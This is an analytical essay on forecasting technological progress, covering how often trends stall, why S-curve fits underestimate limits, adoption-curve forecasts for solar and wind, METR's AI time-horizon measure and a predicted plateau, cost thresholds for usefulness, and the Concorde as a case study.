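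The record superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure, the condition that matters most for power lines and magnets, stayed at 133 K from 1993 until 2026. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, raised it to 151 K. They squeezed crystals of the 1993 material to between 100,000 and 300,000 atmospheres, which raises its superconducting temperature, then cooled them to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure. Most of the gain remained, but warming one sample to room temperature lowered its superconducting temperature from 147 K to 143 K. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, reached room temperature at about 2.6 million atmospheres, in samples at most a few hundredths of a millimeter across. The high-pressure record rose by more than 100 K during the 33 years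 when the ordinary-pressure record stalled.

The land speed record shows how rules can affect a technology's measured progress. Cars with driven wheels held the record until 1963 and had raised it little since 1939. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, jet vehicles then increased the rate of improvement from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. The governing bodies at first treated Craig Breedlove's 407 mph jet run in 1963 as unofficial, partly because his engine did not turn the wheels. In December 1964 they agreed to recognize any vehicle that ran on wheels.

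Andy Green set the current land speed record, 763 mph, in 1997, the year the AI Impacts series ends. ABC News' *Britain's Andy Green sets another speed record* (2026) reports that nobody has come close to matching it. The table therefore omits a further 29-year plateau.

Engineers nearly doubled the longest bridge span in 1931, when the George Washington Bridge opened in New York with a span of 3,501 feet. The Golden Gate Bridge reached 4,200 feet in 1937. American Scientist's *New and Future Bridges* (1998) dates the end of a great era of American bridge building to the end of the 1930s. AI Impacts counts the next 45 years as a plateau, even though the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge beat the Golden Gate by 60 feet in 1964. It is easy to ignore a gain of 1.4% in 27 years when judging by eye, but a strict rule would need a minimum gain that counts as improvement.

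The record for longest bridge span reached 6,532 feet in 1998 with Japan's Akashi Kaikyō Bridge. It grew by an average of 38 feet a year between 1937 and 1998. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* gives a slightly lower average of 35 feet a year since 1826. A forecaster who knew only the long-run average would have been about right for 1998 but wrong for most of the years in between.

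### A rough yearly rate

Dividing 18 stops by 460 years of progress gives 0.039, or about 4% a year. The 460 years include five periods of progress that were still under way when the data ended. Leaving those out would make trends look shorter-lived than they were. If the chance of stopping is the same every year,

chance that a trend lasts t more years = e^(−0.039 × t)

This gives 82% for 5 years, 68% for 10 and 46% for 20.

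The count depends on judgment calls. AI Impacts includes two slowdowns in particle accelerators but notes that progress never stopped, so they are not stalls by the definition used here. The count also leaves out three long periods without improvement that do qualify: superconductors between 1974 and 1986, bridges from 1998 to at least 2020, and land speed after 1997.

| Count | Stops | Years of progress | Yearly rate | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years |
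|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As AI Impacts published it | 18 | 460 | 3.9% | 82% | 68% |
| With accelerator slowdowns as progress | 16 | 485 | 3.3% | 85% | 72% |
| Also adding the three waits | 19 | 451 | 4.2% | 81% | 66% |

The recounts barely change the result. How the researchers chose the series probably matters more. Eight of the eleven come from a project to find sudden jumps, and a trend that moves in jumps is likely to have flat stretches between them. Most of the series also track a record, such as greatest height or speed, which may depend on a handful of projects. The cost of a mass-produced good may stall less often because it depends on thousands of small improvements.

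The hindcasts on cost data also suggest that a stall rate of 4% a year is probably too high for a typical manufactured product, though they can't show by how much. At that rate, about a third of falling costs would have stopped falling within ten years, and forecasts that extended the trend should have been too optimistic on average. The hindcasts showed no detectable bias over that span. Farmer and Lafond did find several clear breaks in their data, but not enough to make the forecasts unreliable overall. But long stalls would be most likely among the 13 technologies they had already excluded.

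The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Eight of the 18 plateaus began between 1933 and 1943, during the Depression and the Second World War. A war can stop many trends at once, so a forecaster following ten technologies should not treat their chances of stalling as independent. The shortest period of progress lasted five years, but at a constant 4% rate, nearly one in five would end sooner. The collection may leave out brief improvements because they don't look like trends. The longest period, 78 years, is less surprising because at this rate about one period in 23 should last that long.

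The rate also doesn't measure how long a stall will last. Most of the plateaus in the collection eventually ended, so a 32% chance of a stall within ten years does not mean a 32% chance that the technology will stop improving permanently.

### Steps, waits and jumps

Some technologies routinely go years between improvements. Sood and colleagues tracked the best commercial product in each of 25 technologies, from light bulbs to car batteries, and recorded every improvement, however small. In 12 of the 25, the estimated average wait between improvements was five years or longer.

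Incandescent bulbs went almost 20 years between improvements on average, and each improvement raised their efficiency by about 12%. Magnetic storage improved by about 42% every 15 months. Optical disks went almost 11 years between improvements, but a typical improvement multiplied their storage density by 3.6, so they still gained roughly 12% a year over the long run, although the definition would class them as stalled for most of their history. A forecaster looking at a period without improvement should therefore compare its length with the technology's earlier gaps between improvements.

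Sood and colleagues also used the earlier data to predict the last five years of each series. Their model, which forecasts the size of the next step and the wait before it, had a median error of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for assuming no change and 0.45 for a steady exponential. Exponential forecasts look better in the cost studies, partly because average costs move more smoothly than the performance of the single best product. The test also favored the step model because the researchers assumed that nothing improved between recorded steps.

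AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a large jump by how many years of progress at the old pace arrived at once. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

Across 38 trends, the researchers found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier pace, 39 of them worth at least a century. Many came from sparse or erratic data, in which a large departure from the trend means little. Only ten events produced a jump of a century or more that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. They included the 93 K superconductor, worth 140 years of progress, and the George Washington Bridge.

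*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump worth a century of progress. Grace calls this an upper bound because the team chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and its author guesses that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 8% of the 50, a quarter of Grace's figure.

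Grace also noticed that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Progress sped up after the first cuprate superconductors, but a jump can also come just before a stall. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. Lasers made the brightest artificial light ten billion times brighter in 16 years, and then the record did not rise for another 19.

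### Nuclear power, where costs rose

In some countries, the cost of nuclear power rose as builders gained experience, rather than levelling off. In the United States, the cost of electricity from new plants doubled or tripled, so extrapolating from an early fall in cost would have wrongly predicted further falls.

In France, one state-owned utility built a large nuclear fleet from a few standard designs, which should have favored learning. Construction costs still rose, though by less than in America. The French national auditors reported in 2012 that, in 2010 prices, construction cost about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the first plant in the main fleet, and €2,060 at Chooz, one of the last. Civaux, finished slightly later, cost about €1,370.

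By contrast, reported construction costs fell in South Korea. In 2016 the energy analyst Jessica Lovering and two colleagues published costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that South Korean costs had roughly halved since the early 1970s. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. Their measure, the "overnight" cost, leaves out interest during construction, so it understates how much delays add to the total. The South Korean figures also come from the industry, which weakens the comparison with France's audited accounts.

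The causes are disputed. One explanation is safety regulation, especially after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when American regulators required changes to plants already under construction. Another is the way Americans built plants. Many utilities ordered their own variants, construction dragged on, and engineering and supervision costs grew faster than equipment costs. These explanations overlap, since a new rule in the middle of a project causes redesign, idle workers and more supervision.

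France had much less variety in reactor designs and owners than the United States, but its costs still rose, which suggests that standardization alone is not enough to keep costs down. French engineers moved to larger and more complex reactors as the program went on, so some of the experience gained on each design did not carry over to the next. South Korea repeated similar designs with the same builders, which fits the view that repetition lowers costs. But three countries are too few to separate the effects of reactor size, regulation and management.

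### Why improvement stops

AI Impacts lists possible causes of plateaus but doesn't match them to particular plateaus. Several causes can act at once, and the evidence for each varies.

Weak demand is easy to overlook as a cause of stalls because further improvement may still be technically possible. After the 1930s, American cities needed fewer record-breaking bridges, and few people have a reason to pay for a car faster than Green's. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds. Falling fuel prices can also make it less worthwhile to develop a more efficient tractor. *Technology Evolution* describes a similar effect in consumer products, where customers value further gains less once performance outpaces their needs, and this affects what companies choose to develop.

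Improvement can also stop because research money and workers move elsewhere. AI Impacts notes that several plateaus coincide with the Second World War, which changed research priorities. In peacetime, firms that expect an old technology to stop improving may move their engineers to its rival, which helps cause the stall they expected.

Regulation can raise costs, as some analysts argue it did for nuclear power. It can also restrict what counts as progress, as the rule about driven wheels did for land speed.

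Improvement can also stop because engineers have found roughly the best version of a design. Sahal called a basic design that engineers refine for decades a "technological guidepost". Improvement restarts when somebody introduces a new design, as happened with the land speed record when jet-powered cars replaced wheel-driven ones. This would explain why some plateaus end in a jump. Scale can also limit improvement, because a bigger machine may no longer fit the system around it.

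Physical limits are the most definite cause of stalls, since no engineer can beat the maximum efficiency of a heat engine or make a transistor smaller than an atom. But scientists can misjudge where a limit lies. Before 1986, many physicists believed that standard theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 K. The record had been stuck at 23 K for 12 years, and this limit seemed to explain why. In 1987, cuprate superconductors passed 90 K.

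## Whether a plateau can be predicted from early data

Physicists misjudged the limit on superconductivity even though they had a theory to work from. Forecasters usually have only a record of past growth. Many fit an S-curve, also called a sigmoid, and treat the point where the fitted curve flattens as a forecast of the limit. The most common S-curve is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k × (t − t₀)))

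Here L is the limit, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, the date after which yearly gains start to shrink. A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its limit. The growth rate is k × (1 − y/L), so a technology at 1% of its limit still grows at 99% of its initial rate.

The table shows two logistic curves that both start at 1 and at first double every year. One has a limit 100 times as high as the other's.

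| Year | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 100,000 | Exponential, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32 |
| 8 | 204 | 255 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 24,700 | 32,768 |

After five years the two curves differ by 3%. Random yearly shocks of 15%, the typical size for solar-module costs, would hide that gap. By year ten one curve is twice as high as the other, but the lower one has already passed its inflection point.

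Even perfect early data may not show where a technology will plateau. Three exact measurements determine the limit of a logistic curve, because its formula has three unknowns, but a forecaster rarely knows that a technology will follow this formula. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially up to half their limit and only then slow down. Measurements taken before that point, however many, could not distinguish a low limit from a high one. Fitting a logistic curve anyway would produce a precise estimate, but the precision would come from the choice of formula.

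Sandberg and colleagues also found that fitted S-curves tend to put the inflection point close to the present, and therefore the limit at about twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising. A paper published in July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect about 14 million people in total, and within 14 months the count was at least ten times as high.

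Sandberg and colleagues recommend using knowledge from outside the curve, such as the size of the population a disease can infect. They also tested whether it helps to know the growth rate in advance. In each of 500 trials, they took five noisy points from before the inflection point of a curve with a limit of 1. The average estimate of the limit was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. This test was too easy, though, because the method assumed from the start that the limit lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer.

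### Why fitted limits come out too low

Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), measured the error in limits estimated from incomplete growth curves. It used simulated technologies with a limit of 10,000, an initial growth rate of 0.3 a year and moderate random noise. Each simulated record held 50 yearly observations and ended at a chosen stage, from 1% to 95% of the limit. For each stage, Wagenvoort fitted a logistic curve to each of 10,000 records and compared the estimated limits with the true one.

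The fitting method transforms each observation y into −log(L/y − 1), where L is the limit. With the right L, the transformed points fall along a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, so the method searches for the L that makes the points as straight as possible. When every observation is far below the limit, raising L shifts the whole line down but leaves it about as straight, so many values of L fit almost equally well.

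When the data stopped at 5% of the true limit, the median estimate of the limit was 40% of the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 20% to 55%. The median fit also put the inflection point seven years ahead instead of ten. The bias was still present when records covered 30% of the curve and disappeared between 30% and 40%. The estimated growth rate was about right at every stage. Early data are therefore much more reliable for estimating how fast a technology is growing than for estimating its limit.

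A more common method, which fits the curve directly to the raw values, gave a median estimate of 70% of the true limit at the same stage. But the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true limit to 20 times the true limit. Wagenvoort suggests that the low estimates help explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

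Wagenvoort's correction estimates the bias by simulation and then removes it:

1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data and keep the estimated growth rate and noise, which are nearly unbiased.
2. Simulate many records with that growth rate and noise and a known limit, and cut them off at different stages.
3. Fit each simulated record, and note the average ratio of the estimated limit to the true one at each stage.
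4. Find the stage at which the simulated fits put the inflection point as far ahead as the real fit does.
5. Divide the real estimate by the ratio for that stage.

Dividing a fitted limit of 400 by a ratio of 0.4 gives a corrected limit of 1,000. In simulations that stopped at 5% of the limit, the median corrected estimate was about right, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 60% to 125% of the true value.

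These simulations came from the same model that the correction assumes, so they show that the arithmetic works but not that real technologies follow that model. The correction also gets worse as noise increases. It did well at a noise level of 0.1 and less well at 0.2, and Wagenvoort estimates 0.52 for solar power and about 0.4 for electric cars. The corrected forecast that solar capacity will grow almost fivefold between 2024 and 2030 is therefore mainly an illustration of the method, as Wagenvoort acknowledges.

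### Forecasts from 120 adoption curves

When early data are uninformative, forecasters can also borrow information from older technologies. With Lafond, Farmer and another colleague, Wagenvoort assembled 120 historical adoption records, from canals to mobile phones, all for technologies that had reached at least 80% of their final level. After the researchers rescaled the records to the same limit, speed and starting date, one curve accounted for 93% of the variation. Its inflection point is at about 46% of the limit, slightly earlier than the logistic curve's.

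The researchers then made forecasts for each technology using only its early data and the range of growth rates and noise levels seen across the collection. Sixty-eight of the records had enough data for a forecast by the time the technology reached 5% of its eventual limit. The typical error in these forecasts was less than a factor of two, even many decades ahead. The curve did better than the logistic at every horizon. A third S-curve, the Gompertz curve, was slightly more accurate over short horizons but underestimated growth over long ones.

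The stated ranges were roughly right, but outcomes exceeded them too often, so the researchers widened them. Two features make the test easier than real forecasting. The assumed growth rates came from an analysis of the complete records, and the researchers knew when each technology had reached 5% because they already knew its limit. A forecaster during the early growth of mobile phones would not have known the limit.

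The uncertainty of a forecast depends heavily on the stage a technology has reached, as solar and wind power show. The method estimates that solar is at 0.3% to 14% of its eventual limit, and its forecast of solar output in 2050 runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold range. The median is 80, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Wind is probably further along, at 12% to 63% of its limit, and its forecast range for 2050 is only 4 to 17 petawatt-hours a year.

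*Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) compared S-curves with a simpler method that extrapolates a series from its own recent changes, using both to forecast the number of research papers in various technical fields. The two methods were about equally accurate for most fields, but for a minority of emerging ones, where forecasts are most useful, the errors of the S-curves were around a hundred times larger.

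### Published limits on solar and wind

Before Wagenvoort's thesis, several researchers had used S-curves to argue that solar and wind growth would soon slow. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, checked this work and examined one recent model of that growth in detail. They found models with too many adjustable parameters for the data, selective use of data, and unjustified assumptions.

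Baumgärtner (2025) reports in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* that many of the published limits are not robust. Worldwide solar and wind deployment had not departed from exponential growth by a statistically significant amount, and the data did not reliably indicate when it would.

This seems to conflict with Wagenvoort's estimate that wind may already be close to halfway to its limit. But a slowdown too small to be statistically significant can still shift an estimate, especially one that also draws on 120 older technologies. Wagenvoort's range for wind also includes a limit eight times the current level. Neither result supports a confident prediction of when wind's growth will end.

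All of these studies concern adoption, meaning how much of a technology people have built or bought, rather than its cost or performance. Adoption has a natural ceiling, because at most 100% of households can own a telephone, and growth slows as fewer households are left without one. Performance may have no ceiling near its present level, and a new design can restart its growth, as the cuprates did for superconductors. Costs can also keep falling after adoption levels off, since solar panels could keep getting cheaper after the world has built all it needs. The regular shape of the 120 adoption records is therefore weak evidence about the shape of a performance curve.

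### How METR measures AI progress

The same dispute about exponentials and S-curves has arisen over AI. It centers on a performance measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR collects software and research tasks, times skilled people on them, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

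Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a system with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. This curve describes one system across task lengths, while the dispute is about how h changes from year to year.

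A long time horizon doesn't make a system reliable. METR also reports the horizon at an 80% success rate, but according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page on the measure, measuring it at 99% would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR found that AI systems score much lower when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

METR (2026) reports that the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The pace seems to have increased. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, puts the doubling time on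 METR's chart at four months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 8.

The horizons are much less certain than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be affected if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

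METR's measurements are weakest for long tasks. When METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Evaluators also can't put an upper bound on a system's ability unless it fails some tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so it was hard to say how much better it was than earlier systems.

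The unit may also distort the shape of the curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If so, the fast doubling since 2024 is even more remarkable, because the best systems were then moving beyond this easy range.

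### A predicted plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted two alternatives to METR's exponential, using the horizons of 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025.

One of the curves Ge and colleagues fitted was a single S-curve, and they found that its inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve but found an inflection point far in the future. The disagreement probably comes from how they measured errors. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the time horizon, so doubling from 5 minutes to 10 matters as much as doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few systems with the longest horizons.

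Their other alternative treats AI ability as the product of two technologies:

horizon = a × base ability × (1 + b × reasoning ability)

Base ability comes from training larger models on more data. Reasoning ability comes from training a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. When one technology levels off as another takes off, the product of their curves can keep growing quickly for years and look exponential. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off.

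The plateau follows from the model's assumptions, because a product of two quantities that each have a limit must also have a limit, regardless of the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that progress would continue if another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrived, and that their model can't predict whether one will.

The comparison of fits is also weak evidence. The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 204 for the two-technology model and 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues fitted the single S-curve to minimize exactly this error, while METR minimized a different one. The two-technology model also uses six parameters to describe the trend, compared with two for the exponential. All three were judged on the data used to fit them, and as the hindcasts of Nordhaus's cost formula showed, a model can fit known data well and still forecast poorly. Ge and colleagues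 acknowledge these problems and present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

### What happened after February 2026

The single S-curve failed almost at once. Its limit is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's estimates for leading systems released in the spring and summer of 2025 were roughly one and a half to two and a quarter hours, so the limit would be three to four and a half hours. By mid-January, METR had already put Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the paper's 15 systems, at about five hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% range 5.3 to 66). METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is inexact, but 12 hours is far above the predicted limit.

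People who extrapolated the exponential also underestimated progress. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and gave a one in five chance that it would be under 15 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

The two-technology model predicted fast growth until July, so the result for Opus 4.6 doesn't count against it. The model has to be tested on what happened afterward. On November 20, METR updated its measurements and added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential. Systems did worse on tasks that call for judgment. AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

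METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also estimated that progress had sped up. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. But even the low end of the range is a speedup, whereas Ge and colleagues had predicted a slowdown.

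The predicted plateau had therefore not appeared by November 2026. The months since July are a short test on their own, because an exponential with a four-month doubling time rises only 2.2-fold between July 3 and November 20, less than the uncertainty in a single horizon estimate like the one for Opus 4.6. The faster progress over the whole year strengthens the evidence against the plateau.

No measurement available in February 2026 could have distinguished the exponential from the two-technology model, because their forecasts were nearly identical until July. The exponential had the better record afterward, but that does not show that exponential growth will continue. If the horizon follows a logistic curve whose limit is 20 times its present level, its growth rate would now be only 5% below the initial rate, a smaller change than the 10% by which doubling times vary with the method of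 analysis. Forecasters can rule out a limit just above today's horizon with some confidence, but the curve contains almost no information about a limit 20 times higher. The historical frequency of stalls, about 4% a year in the AI Impacts collection, is a better starting point than the shape of the curve for estimating the chance that the trend ends in a given year.

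## When an improving technology becomes useful

An early performance curve contains little information about where it will flatten, but forecasters often need to know only when the technology will be good enough for a particular job. That date doesn't depend on where the curve flattens, provided it flattens beyond the level the job requires.

A technology becomes useful for a job when its performance, reliability and cost together beat the existing alternative, so the threshold depends on the job as much as on the technology. Solar cells cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956, in 2013 dollars, according to Farmer and Lafond. Two years later, engineers put them on the Vanguard I satellite, where nobody could replace a dead battery. Solar cells took about six more decades to compete with coal and gas plants on the electricity grid.

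People often mistake other events for the threshold at which a technology becomes useful. A record is the best result anyone has achieved, regardless of expense. A demonstration shows that a machine can work at least once, usually with its builders present. Price parity on one component leaves out the cost of everything else the job needs. Wide adoption is a better sign of usefulness, but it can come years after the threshold, because people replace old equipment slowly, or before it, when a government subsidizes the technology.

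A technology becomes useful when it meets the last of its requirements. Suppose a delivery robot will be cheap enough in 2028 and fast enough in 2030, but not reliable enough until 2036. A forecast based only on its price would be eight years too early.

Engineers can sometimes trade one requirement against another, such as cost against reliability. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), puts the average lifetime cost of electricity from large new solar plants at $44 per megawatt-hour. At good sites, solar with enough batteries to deliver power around the clock with 95% reliability costs somewhat under $85. Electricity from new gas plants costs $50 to $60 where gas is cheap and close to $100 in Italy, Germany and Japan. Solar alone is therefore cheaper than new gas in most places while the sun shines,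 but round-the-clock solar is cheaper only where gas is expensive and sunshine is plentiful.

### Years to the threshold

If a cost is falling steadily toward a known target, the waiting time depends on the size of the gap and the speed of the fall:

years to threshold = ln(current cost ÷ required cost) ÷ yearly fall in log cost

Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper on average. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and the log cost of modules was falling by 0.10 a year, so modules should have caught up in about 11 years, in 2024. The rival's 2013 price would have been 27 cents per watt. By 2023 modules cost about 23 cents in the same dollars, so they were cheaper than the imagined rival slightly ahead of schedule.

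Real rivals also change, so the gap closes at a rate equal to the difference between the two trends. If the rival's log cost also falls by 0.05 a year, the wait doubles to 22 years. If both fall equally fast, the gap never closes. A rival can also become more expensive. Dardour and colleagues report that a worldwide shortage of gas turbines, partly due to demand from data centers, has roughly doubled the cost of building an efficient gas plant in the United States, to about $2,400 per kilowatt. This made solar projects there more competitive even without improvements in solar.

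Random shocks make the date uncertain. The table shows the chance that solar modules are cheaper than the rival in a given year. It applies Farmer and Lafond's formula to their example, using their solar module values of 0.15 for volatility and 0.63 for autocorrelation.

| Years after 2013 | Rival's price never changes | Rival's price as volatile as solar's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 8 | 32% | 37% |
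| 11 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 66% | 62% |
| 20 | 78% | 71% |
| 30 | 89% | 81% |

The median time until modules become cheaper is 11 years in both columns. Even if the competing technology's price never changes, there is a 10% chance that modules are already cheaper after five years and a 22% chance that they are still more expensive after twenty. Both outcomes are more likely if the competing price is more volatile.

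The spread of crossing dates is also lopsided, because the time to crossing is the remaining gap divided by the rate of improvement. With 33 yearly changes and this much autocorrelation, the estimated drift of −0.10 has a standard error of about 0.036. If the true rate of improvement is one standard error lower, the crossing moves from year 11 to year 17, but if it is one standard error higher, the crossing moves only to year 8. A forecast that gives a single date will therefore tend to miss by more when the crossing comes late than when it comes early.

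### When nobody knows the required level

The formula also needs a target, and forecasters often know the target only roughly. A mistake in the required cost moves the date by

error in years = ln(factor by which the target is wrong) ÷ yearly fall in log cost

A tenfold mistake has a natural logarithm of 2.30. It therefore moves the date when a technology becomes useful by 23 years at solar's rate of 0.10 a year, and by more than a century at primary aluminum's 2% a year.

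The same mistake matters much less when costs fall very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmark tests has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold mistake about how cheap an AI system must be to replace some service moves the forecast date by only about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years).

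That rate is an average, however. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a system first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At the slower rate, a tenfold error in price amounts to 18 months. The slowdown matters more for larger gaps, since a thousandfold gap would take 2.7 years to close at 13-fold a year but 4.5 years at 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye also acknowledge that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. If a person still has to check each answer, the price of producing it is only part of the cost of the job.

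Falling prices are much less helpful for predicting when a technology will become useful if the unknown is reliability. The 13-fold figure describes the price of a level of performance that some system has already reached. If a job needs a success rate that no system has reached, there is no price to extrapolate, and waiting for today's systems to get cheaper won't help.

A forecaster could apply the same formula to failure rates. Suppose nobody knows whether a job tolerates one failure in 100 attempts or only one in 10,000. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 100, which has a natural logarithm of 4.6. If failures halve every year, the uncertainty about when the technology becomes useful is 6.6 years. If the failure rate falls by 0.10 a year in log terms, it is 46 years. But few technologies have a long record of failure rates from which to estimate the trend.

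Such records also require many attempts. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 consecutive successes. For less than once in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000. Each gain in reliability therefore makes the next one harder to measure, which is one reason METR does not report time horizons at a 99% success rate.

However, a low price can make up for unreliability when it is also cheap to tell good results from bad ones, because users can retry until an attempt succeeds. A system that fails 10% of the time would fail three times in a row only 0.1% of the time if the failures were independent. In practice, repeated attempts by one system tend to fail on the same hard cases, so the gain is usually smaller. Retrying also doesn't help when a mistake does its damage before anyone checks.

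### Supersonic airliners

Supersonic airliners became possible decades ago but never came into wide use. Concorde, a British and French airliner that first flew in 1969, cruised at about twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. Airliners today still fly at roughly 885 km/h, the speed of the Boeing 707.

In the late 1950s, a British government committee argued that a supersonic airliner could be as economical as ordinary ones. Its wings would produce about half as much lift for a given amount of drag, so it would burn more fuel, but it could also make more trips. This argument held only while fuel was a small part of an airline's operating costs. The Boeing 747 then made ordinary flights much cheaper per seat, and oil prices rose steeply in 1973. Concorde burned close to a ton of fuel per seat to cross the Atlantic, roughly four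 times as much as a 747.

The forecasts of cost and demand were also wrong. When Britain and France signed their agreement in 1962, they expected development to cost £70 million. By 1976 it had cost £1.5 to £2.1 billion, or seven to nine times the estimate after adjusting for inflation. The manufacturers expected to sell 350 aircraft. Sixteen airlines held options on 74 at the time of the first flight, but only the British and French state airlines bought any. The manufacturers built 20, including prototypes and test aircraft, and 14 entered airline service.

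In 1997 a round trip between New York and London on Concorde cost $7,995, about 30 times the cheapest fare on the route. It saved about eight hours, so choosing it over the cheapest seat made sense only for passengers who valued an hour at nearly $1,000. The premium over a first-class ticket was much smaller, and Concorde drew its customers from people who would otherwise have flown first class. It crossed the usefulness threshold for wealthy travelers between a few cities and stayed in service from 1976 to 2003. But its fares never came close to repaying the cost of development, which the British and French governments had covered.

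Noise was a separate obstacle that lower fares could not have removed. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had military aircraft produce 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months of 1964 to test public tolerance. The tests helped turn public opinion against supersonic travel. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA barred civil aircraft from breaking the sound barrier over land. Airliners could then fly at supersonic speeds only over the ocean, which shrank the market for supersonic aircraft and so raised the cost of each one.

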